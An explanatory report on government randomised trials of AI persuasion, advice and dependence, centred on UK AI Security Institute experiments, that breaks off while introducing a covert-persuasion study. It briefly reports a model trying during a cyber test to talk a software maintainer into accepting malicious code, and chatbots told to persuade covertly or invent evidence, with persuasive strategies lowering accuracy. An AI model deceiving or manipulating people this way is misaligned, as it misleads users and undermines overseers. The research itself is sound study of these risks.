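# Government trials of AI's social effects: persuasion, advice and dependence

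## What the trials measure and who can run them

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots, and governments want to know how the conversations affect them. People may change their political opinions, act on advice about health or money, or come to rely on a chatbot for company. Ministers and regulators deciding whether to step in usually work from surveys, complaints and press reports, which cannot show whether chatbots caused these effects. If a survey finds that heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely.

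Asking users what influenced them is not much better, because people are bad at identifying what influenced their decisions. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) described a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 86% of participants followed the advice of its model, Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that Claude had influenced their decision. Some of those who followed the advice would have made the same choice without it, so the 86% figure alone doesn't measure Claude's influence. To find out how many, a researcher needs a second group who decided without the advice.

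### How a randomised trial works

A randomised controlled trial provides that second group. Researchers assign people to different conditions by chance, so the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, loneliness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the condition caused the difference.

In an invented example, a town is arguing about whether to charge drivers for entering the centre, and 200 residents rate their support for the charge from 0 to 100. A computer picks 100 of them at random to discuss the charge with a chatbot that argues in favour. The other 100 talk to the same chatbot about holidays. Each group is an *arm* of the trial, and the holiday group is the *control* arm, used for comparison. Both arms start at an average of 50. Afterwards the first arm averages 58 and the control arm 53, perhaps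 because the local paper ran a favourable story about the charge that morning. The first arm rose by 8 points, but the *average effect* of the chatbot's arguments is the 5-point gap between the arms. The average does not show how individuals differed, and some residents may have moved by 20 points and others in the opposite direction.

People also drop out, which researchers call *attrition*. Suppose 20 residents found the chatbot's arguments so irritating that they quit before the second rating, and that they would have rated the charge 38 on average. The 80 who stayed average 63, so the apparent effect doubles to 10 points. People who leave for unrelated reasons mostly just shrink the sample, but when the condition itself drives people away, the comparison is biased because chance no longer decides who is in each group.

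*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists, and a trial of 200 people does not have much. If the residents' ratings typically lie about 25 points from the average, two groups of 100 will differ by more than 3.5 points about one time in three by chance, so a gap of 5 is weak evidence of a real effect. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 5-point effect, the town would need about 400 people in each arm. For a 1-point effect, it would need nearly 10,000 in each. Governments often ask questions that require large trials. To learn whether a new model persuades people better than last year's, for instance, a researcher has to compare two effects that may be only a point or two apart. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on financial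 and emotional decisions with 233 participants, a sample that can reveal large effects but will miss most small ones.

In a large trial, a researcher who searches through thousands of answers can nearly always find an effect somewhere, such as among the over-60s or on one question out of twelve. *Preregistration* guards against this. Researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analyses before they collect the data, so readers can compare the results with the plan. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) preregistered all four experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and separately preregistered the tournament that supplied some of the human persuaders.

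### Opinion, action and attachment

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defined influence as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. A trial therefore needs a control arm to estimate what people would have done, believed or felt otherwise, and it has to measure actions, beliefs and feelings in different ways.

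Persuasion trials measure changes in belief. Researchers record an opinion before and after a conversation, as in the example of the town, and can do so online in one sitting. Persuasion therefore costs the least of the three to study at scale, and the largest trial so far, with 76,977 participants, measured it. However, a change recorded minutes after a conversation may fade, and a shift of a few points may not change how anyone votes. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted real donations to charity.

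Trials of advice measure what people do after receiving it. If someone asks a chatbot whether to confront a manager or change their diet, researchers must follow up days or weeks later to learn what the person did. Unless they can observe the action, they have to rely on the participant's own account. Following advice is neither good nor bad in itself, so a useful trial also measures how things turned out.

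Dependence takes the longest to measure. Emotional dependence means a growing desire for contact with an AI system without matching enjoyment or benefit, so researchers have to track at least desire and enjoyment over several weeks. Gausen reported that in a month-long AISI trial with 3,500 people, emotional conversations improved people's mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. A trial that stopped after the first conversation would have recorded only the improvement in mood. However, participants are more likely to drop out of long trials, and because each study measures dependence on its own scale, effect sizes are hard to compare across trials.

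Gausen's team also sorts influence by whether the model deceives, persuades or behaves like a social partner. Developers may find this division more useful because they can change a model's behaviour, but it does not correspond exactly to the effects on people. For example, a chatbot might spend weeks building rapport with someone and then use that rapport to change their vote.

### Why testing the model is not enough

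Most evaluations of AI influence involve no human participants. Gausen ranked five methods by roughly how much effort they take. The simplest is a refusal benchmark, a fixed set of requests that tests whether a model will agree to manipulate someone. Automated conversations between the model and a simulated user come next, then red teaming, in which experts try to draw bad behaviour out of the model. Analysts can also study logs of real conversations after release. Randomised trials with people come last, and Gausen's team considers them the gold standard for measuring effects on behaviour and psychology.

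The cheaper methods are limited because influence depends on more than the model's words. Some people are easier to sway than others, influence can build up over repeated conversations, and the setting in which a company deploys a model changes how much harm it can do. RealityTest, a benchmark that the AI Security Institute released in June 2026, checks whether AI systems disclose their identity when a user asks. A regulator can learn from it how often a model would mislead someone about being a machine, but not whether that person would believe the model and behave differently as a result. Tests with simulated users cannot settle this either, unless somebody has first shown that simulated users change their minds as people do. Logs record real people, but without a control group a regulator cannot tell from them whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use AI more.

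Automated tests are faster than trials. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but a trial can take months, and the company may have replaced the model by the time it ends. A sensible government would probably want both, with occasional trials to check whether the automated tests predict effects on people.

### What a state needs

State capacity here means everything a public body needs to run a trial of AI's social effects and use the results. It first needs a mandate to study ordinary users as well as, say, hackers. It also needs money, and staff who can both work with AI models and design experiments on people.

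These trials need thousands of participants and a defensible way of choosing them. Most online studies use a *quota sample*, a group of volunteers that matches the population on traits such as age, sex or ethnicity. But people who volunteer for online studies may differ from everyone else in ways that quotas don't capture, such as how comfortable they are with chatbots. For a *probability sample*, researchers draw people at random from a list covering the population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. This gives firmer grounds for statements about the public but costs more.

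How much access to the model researchers need depends on the trial. The public version may be enough to test a released chatbot. Researchers need some way to alter the model if they want to compare warmer or more argumentative versions, and they need data that only the company holds if they want to see how people use it at home. An ethics committee must also approve the study before it starts. Approval is harder to get than for most surveys, because a trial of manipulation may deliberately expose people to it.

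The body running a trial must also be free to publish findings that embarrass a minister or a company whose cooperation it relies on. It also needs an official or politician who has a decision to make and will use the results. Agencies in the United States and the European Union have a different mix of these assets from Britain's.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has done more of this work than any other public body. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It describes itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although by October 2026 the AI minister was speaking for a newer Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

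The AI Security Institute has large resources for a research body of this kind. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gave this as a single sum rather than a yearly amount. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan, the AI minister, counted over a hundred technical experts on the staff, though most of their work is not on social effects. Paying participants takes little of the money. At an assumed £3 each, 77,000 people would cost about £230,000, less than 0.5% of a year's budget. Another government would probably find it much harder to recruit experienced staff than to pay participants.

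The institute's mandate fits the work less well. When the institute changed its name in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then the secretary of state responsible for it, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Becoming too attached to a companion app does not obviously belong on that list. AISI nonetheless kept a Human Influence team, whose research question covers both how AI systems could influence people's views and how they could reduce individual autonomy. The team's review of its first two years, the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), dated 7 December, begins with security cases: false identities that state-linked actors use to get hired, extremist recruitment, influence operations,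 and a model that tried during a cyber test to talk a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Persuasion trials fit easily with these cases, but trials of personal advice and attachment depend more on the part of the research question about autonomy.

According to the review, the team has run dozens of empirical studies with over 80,000 participants. In a talk a year earlier, Gausen put the total at nearly 100,000, and the three studies in that talk add up to about 96,500. The two totals are hard to reconcile, but they may count different things. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations, so a total depends heavily on whether it counts people or conversations. The review's figure is more recent and lower. Few university groups could run studies on either scale.

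Universities nevertheless help AISI reach that scale. Eight people from AISI, Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics wrote up the experiments on expert persuaders, and Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield, AISI's research director, each listed both Oxford and AISI as affiliations. Such arrangements let a government body draw on specialists in political persuasion without hiring all of them, and give academics a sponsor who can pay for very large samples.

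AISI also funds outside groups' own work with more than £15 million in grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one scheme with £5 million to give in awards of up to £200,000 per project. At £3 per person, the largest award would not quite cover payments to participants in the largest persuasion trial, so grants suit smaller or different questions. In November 2025 the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin won AISI funding to study companion apps, chatbots that companies present as friends or partners. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity's AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* (2025), the project covers how the apps use deceptive interface design, how their conversations escalate engagement and foster emotional dependency, and what the apps do with personal data. The team planned to report in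 2026. These questions are mainly about how companies build the apps. The answers could help a regulator identify which features to worry about, but a trial would still have to show what those features do to users.

AISI is unusually close to the policymakers it serves. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In November, AISI's two directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister and published the letter on the institute's website.

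AISI lacks legal power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, noted that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. That cooperation faltered in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The committee listed the lack of power over model access among ten gaps in British law. Narayan had said a few weeks earlier that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

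A 17-day delay matters less for trials of social effects than for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, which are most useful before release. A trial of social effects can begin once a chatbot is on sale, using the same one as the public. Companies' records of what users say to these systems month after month are harder to replace, and AISI has to ask for them.

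## A persuasion trial with 76,977 people

Between December 2024 and May 2025, AISI and researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT tested how far chatbots could shift the political opinions of British adults. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports 76,977 participants across three experiments. This total counts people once for each experiment they joined, and many joined more than one. Based on account numbers at Prolific, the company that recruited them, 42,357 different people took part.

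In *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers, AISI acknowledged that there was little evidence of anyone using chatbots for malicious persuasion on a large scale. It wanted to know where the danger would come from if that changed, because the answer affects what a government should do. If larger models persuade better, influence will concentrate in the few companies that can afford to build them, and a regulator will have only those companies to watch. If special training matters more, anyone with a small open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, might be able to build a strong persuader. If chatbots persuade mainly by using what they know about a person, a government would naturally start with privacy law.

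The British science department paid for the research, which also used Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*).

### How the experiments worked

Each participant first wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and an AI model screened out people whose answers made no sense. The remaining participants each received a randomly chosen political statement, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words.

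Most of them then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of the statement without revealing that aim. They had to exchange at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. Longer conversations earned them no extra pay, yet the average one lasted seven turns and nine minutes. People in the control group mostly chatted about harmless subjects such as cats or working from home. Everyone then answered the three questions again and learned what the study was about. Three review bodies had approved the plan.

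The three experiments had different jobs:

- **The December study** (29,560 participants) compared 13 models on ten issues. They ranged from a Chinese open-weight model with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A second round of conversations, all with GPT-4o, covered hundreds more issues and supplied examples for training.
- **The March study** (27,605 participants) tested whether the researchers could use those examples to make models more persuasive.
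- **The April study** (19,812 participants) compared GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025.

Together the experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the extra round in December brought the total to more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the issues as politically balanced, though the balance is rough. By their own classification, about 49% of the statements in the larger set leaned towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives.

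The computer randomly assigned people to models. In most conversations, it also randomly chose one of eight persuasion strategies for the model to follow and used a virtual coin toss to decide whether to give the model information about the person. A single conversation could therefore help estimate several effects. For example, a conversation about housing with GPT-4.5, using storytelling and no personal data, helped estimate the effects of the model, the strategy and the data. Without this design, the researchers would have needed a separate large trial for each question.

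### How far opinions moved

A persuasive conversation moved opinion an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side compared with the control group, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the statement beforehand. These are large effects for a nine-minute text conversation. Some participants instead read a single 200-word message, which moved them 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved people about 3 points further.

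A month after the December study, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the effect of GPT-4o's conversations had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 in the first round and from 9.0 to 3.75 in the second, so between 36% and 42% of it remained. The effect of the written message lasted better, falling from 6.1 points to 3.0, which left almost no gap between people who had talked to the chatbot and people who had only read its message. The 3.0 figure is imprecise (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5), but the advantage of conversation shrank by more than chance would easily explain. A government that looked only at the immediate results would probably overrate that advantage. The researchers didn't measure opinions in between, so the trial cannot show how much of the effect would remain after a few days, such as when someone talks to a chatbot shortly before an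 election.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a determined campaigner could achieve by combining the best model, strategy and training. They fitted a statistical model to part of the data and used it to predict which of the remaining conversations would persuade most. Simply picking the combination with the highest score would have been unreliable, because some of the hundreds of small groups would score well by luck. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. With only 500 conversations, chance alone could make the 15.9 figure wrong by a point or more.

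### What made a chatbot more persuasive

Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models a participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments added age, gender, education, party and other details. They also trained models on personalised conversations. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no single method added as much as 1 point. This is reassuring for people who fear that a chatbot will find the argument that works on them and nobody else. But the models worked from questionnaire answers, so the result doesn't cover a companion chatbot that can draw on a year of private conversations with its user.

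The strategy mattered more. Compared with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6. Letting the model mix all the strategies added 1.37 points. Storytelling made no difference, and appealing to the person's moral values did slightly worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, did worst, at 1.5 points below the basic instruction. Human canvassers have had some success with that method, but people may respond differently to sympathetic questions from a machine.

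Models that made more factual claims tended to persuade better. Across the strategies, each additional claim went with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so part of that relationship may come from something else the strategies changed, such as how confident the model sounded.

The results of extra training have the most worrying implications, although they need careful reading. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers then tried a *reward model*, a second AI that predicts how much each possible reply will shift the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.32 points for the open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop,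 went from 5.9 points to 9.0, slightly above GPT-4o's 8.6 in the same experiment. Commercial models gained only 0.63 on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. The trial shows that the method works, but it doesn't show that such people could easily copy it. The laptop-sized model drafted the replies, but a much larger commercial model chose among them. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had adapted through OpenAI's paid service, using 56,283 conversations from their own experiment. A hostile group would have needed a good substitute for it and a large stock of conversations with recorded changes of opinion. Imitation training, which changes the small model itself and needs no outside help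 afterwards, raised Llama 8B only to 6.7 points.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers also checked whether the chatbots' claims were accurate. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. On a test set of 198 messages, the automatic scores agreed well with the average judgement of two professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84). All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, so the researchers did not test the scoring against human judgement on the other models.

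Chatbots' claims were less accurate in many of the conditions that made them more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in the March study and from 82% to 72% in April. Since this was nominally the same model in both months, the difference suggests that the gaps between strategies are more reliable than the percentages. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, chatbots made about 22 claims each instead of the usual 5 or 6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%.

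The evidence suggests that false claims did not make the chatbots more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a chatbot which runs out of accurate evidence has to start "grasping at straws", which would make the false claims a by-product of producing so many claims. The researchers tested whether lying helps by instructing one large model to invent evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. It persuaded no better than the same model using the ordinary facts-and-evidence strategy. This was a weak test, because the instruction to lie reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the other conditions too, more false claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

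If that is right, a rule against false claims could make what voters hear more accurate without making chatbots much less persuasive. Ethan Porter, a George Washington University researcher who was not involved in the trial, was more hopeful. He told Scientific American that people do not reject facts just because they conflict with prior beliefs.

### How many people a trial needs

An effect of 9.4 points would have shown up in a trial of a few hundred people. The researchers needed tens of thousands because they wanted to measure much smaller differences, such as the 0.43 points from personalisation. The standard formula, which *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* sets out, gives the number of people per arm:

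n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here δ is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. The two z values depend on the risk of error the researchers will accept. Setting z₁ at 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and setting z₂ at 0.84 gives the trial a statistical power of 80%. The square of their sum is 7.84.

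If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the town example, the top of the formula is 2 × 625 × 7.84 = 9,800. Dividing this by the square of the effect size gives the number of people needed in each arm. Detecting a 10-point effect takes 9,800 / 10² = 98 people. Detecting a 1-point effect, one tenth the size, takes a hundred times as many, which is the town's figure of nearly 10,000.

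Asking participants for their opinions beforehand greatly reduces the number of people a trial needs. Most of the spread in the final ratings comes from differences that existed before the trial, and researchers can remove much of it if they know each person's first rating. The required sample size is then multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second ratings. With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 0.36, and detecting the 1-point effect takes about 3,500 people per arm instead of 9,800.

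These values are realistic for the British trial. In the March study, people who started one point higher than others ended 0.79 points higher on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 if the ratings were equally spread before and after. The April comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o, with about 5,300 people per version, had a standard error of 0.30 points, close to the 0.29 that the formula gives under these assumptions.

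| Difference to detect | Assumptions | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points of opinion | Standard deviation of 25 | 98 |
| 1 point | Standard deviation of 25 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | Same, with a first rating correlated 0.8 | 3,500 |
| 0.43 points (personalisation) | Same, with a first rating correlated 0.8 | 19,000 |
| A harm that rises from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | Yes-or-no outcome | 23,500 |

The trial could measure the effect of personalisation because about 45,000 conversations used personal data and about as many did not. A smaller trial would probably have reported no effect, and readers might have concluded that there was none.

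The last row of the table matters for the more serious harms that worry governments. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people would suffer a crisis over a given period without using a chatbot, and that using one doubles the risk. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), and the formula becomes n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)². With p₁ at 0.001 and p₂ at 0.002, it gives about 23,500 people per arm, with about 24 cases expected in one arm and 47 in the other. The trial would need 47,000 people in total, more than the number of different people in the largest persuasion trial ever run, and researchers would have to follow them for as long as the harm takes to appear. Doubling a rare risk could hurt thousands of people among millions of chatbot users, but a trial of ordinary size would almost certainly miss it.

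### When a trial needs more models

The researchers wanted to know whether larger models persuade better, a question that more participants alone may not answer. They measured size by the amount of computing used in a model's main training. They could answer the question well for ten open-weight models because they had given all ten the same post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Among these models, ten times as much computing was associated with an extra 1.83 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25).

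Governments mostly care about the models that companies release. The trial included seven that their developers had trained in their own ways, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Among these seven, the estimated gain in persuasion from ten times the computing was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Given that interval, larger commercial models might be slightly less persuasive than smaller ones, or they might gain as much from size as the open-weight models did.

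Thousands of people had talked to most of these models, and the researchers knew how persuasive each one was to within about a point. But the seven models differed in many ways besides size, so adding participants could not remove the uncertainty about the effect of size, just as adding pupils to a trial of teaching methods in seven schools would not remove the effect of other differences between the schools. If developers' training choices typically pushed a model 1.5 points above or below what its size would predict, the estimated effect of size would be uncertain by more than a point in either direction, even if a million people talked to each model. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many models with a similar range of sizes.

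In the April study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed both were the same size. Using results from all their models, they predicted that a hundredfold increase in computing would add only 3.2 points. They concluded that future gains in persuasion are more likely to come from post-training than from size. That seems plausible, but the conclusion relies heavily on one pair of models, and OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed between them.

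Outsiders also don't know how large the commercial models are, so the researchers relied on estimates, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI. Their figures for GPT-4o are inconsistent. The article gives the computing used to train it as about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a list in the supplement gives about 1.5 × 10²⁶, four times as much. On the researchers' fitted line, a fourfold error corresponds to about one point of persuasion. Recruiting another 50,000 people would not supply the missing information. A government would learn more by getting the true figures from the companies, along with several versions of one model that differ in a single respect.

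### Who left and who took part

Only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants dropped out, depending on the round of conversations, but the rate varied between arms. In the December study, 10.6% of the people who talked to the smallest model dropped out, compared with 3.1% in the control arm, perhaps because the model was poor at conversation.

To check whether this distorted the results, the researchers repeated their analyses as if everyone who left had kept their original opinion. The estimates hardly changed. GPT-4.5's effect in April, for instance, fell from 10.5 points to 10.1. Some of those who left may have moved away from the chatbot's position, but too few people left to change the main finding. If 3% of people had left and each had moved 20 points against the chatbot, the average effect would still have been about 8.5 points. The one-month results are less certain because they include only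 people who came back.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the participants as a convenience sample and do not claim that they represent the British public, as a quota sample would try to do. Weighting the main analyses to match the 2021 census on age, sex and education gave nearly identical results. But neither quotas nor weighting can correct for a trait such as willingness to spend nine minutes discussing tax with a chatbot. Citing earlier comparisons between online workers and national samples, the researchers argue that the ranking of methods should carry over to the public better than the exact size of the effects. So it is safer to conclude that facts beat storytelling in these conversations than that a chatbot would move the average Briton by 9.4 points.

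Finding this many volunteers was hard. *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments* (Denison, 2026) describes how Prolific recruited for an unnamed client on a project whose numbers match this one. Prolific had to admit people from its waiting list to enlarge its British pool. Nearly half of the 76,977 participations came from people who had already been in one of the experiments, and so knew from the explanation at the end that the chatbot might be trying to persuade them. Random assignment keeps the comparisons fair, but these people may react differently from people who suspect nothing. A smaller country that wanted a trial of this size in its own language might run out of volunteers.

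### A record of 2025 models

The newest model in the trial dates from spring 2025, and none of Anthropic's Claude models were included. Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models released later in 2025 and found Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, as the British results would suggest, but made GPT substantially less persuasive, so the best strategy evidently depends on the model. A government that wants current figures will have to repeat at least part of the trial as models change, but it can probably use far fewer people if it only needs to detect differences of 2 or 3 points.

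The design of the experiments may also have made the chatbots look more persuasive than they would be in everyday life. Participants had signed up for a paid study and had nothing else competing for their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot in their own time. Participants also gave up nothing by moving a slider. Later experiments, including those that Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, test whether a chatbot can get people to do something that takes time or money.

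## Trials of real donations and expert persuaders

AISI and its university partners ran two preregistered experiments on political action, in September 2025 and March 2026, and published the results in April. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Most participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition, child poverty or the treatment of mother pigs. About a fifth were in the control group and discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling.

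### Petitions and charity gifts

The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the campaign and clicked to sign. In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used newer models and different strategies, it raised the share by 19.7 points.

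The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. The conversation raised donations by 8p on average. It also led people to make 2.3 extra clicks in a dull task that earned the organisation 3p a click, but that result is no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition is excluded.

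Attitudes also changed in the second experiment, where support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue, the best approach in the trial with 76,977 participants, was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the methods raised it by 23.7.

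The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies and, in the first experiment, 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably conclude that they found no evidence of a link, but these numbers are not strong evidence against one either. With only eight data points, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.8. The figures also compare methods rather than people, so they don't show whether someone whose mind changed was more likely to sign.

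The finding about factual arguments is firmer, because in both experiments they had an advantage in changing attitudes but not in getting people to sign. A further analysis suggests this is because attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among existing supporters. Someone who has always disliked facial recognition has little to learn from a list of facts, but may never have signed a petition. A regulator that screened models only by how far they shift opinions could therefore miss one that is very good at getting supporters to act.

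### Debaters and canvassers

A persuasive chatbot may be no better than a good human campaigner, in which case its main effect would be to make campaigning cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, they rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after talking.

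The human persuaders had a financial incentive to do well. The four best in most groups won between £250 and £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. They also chose the ten issues for everyone.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
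| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | £24 an hour, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Championship debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

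The last row comes from a separate analysis, so its two figures add up to slightly more than the others do. In the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

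Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies was far more effective. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and these ratings fell by more than their ratings of how well it understood them.

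The AI's lead over experts therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. The chat software also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited, which would have slowed them somewhat. The lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words in a second. But a tie with the 43 championship debaters is not very reassuring, because a company can run thousands of copies of the AI at once.

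Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by 21.3p, about three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the neutral-chat control arm had only 341 people, and the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The direct gap between the AI and the canvassers, 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p), is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the control arm.

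Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, fairly objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. AppcoUK's canvassers had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50 each, and those donors gave their own money rather than a bonus they had received a few minutes earlier.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The follow-up was not preregistered, but it is the longest for any trial of persuasion by chatbot, and it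 suggests that a single conversation with a chatbot still has a small, real effect on opinions months later.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these participants agreed to sit down and talk about a subject that the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The three researchers, from Columbia and Yale, built a service similar to ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the service for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three arms for the next eight:

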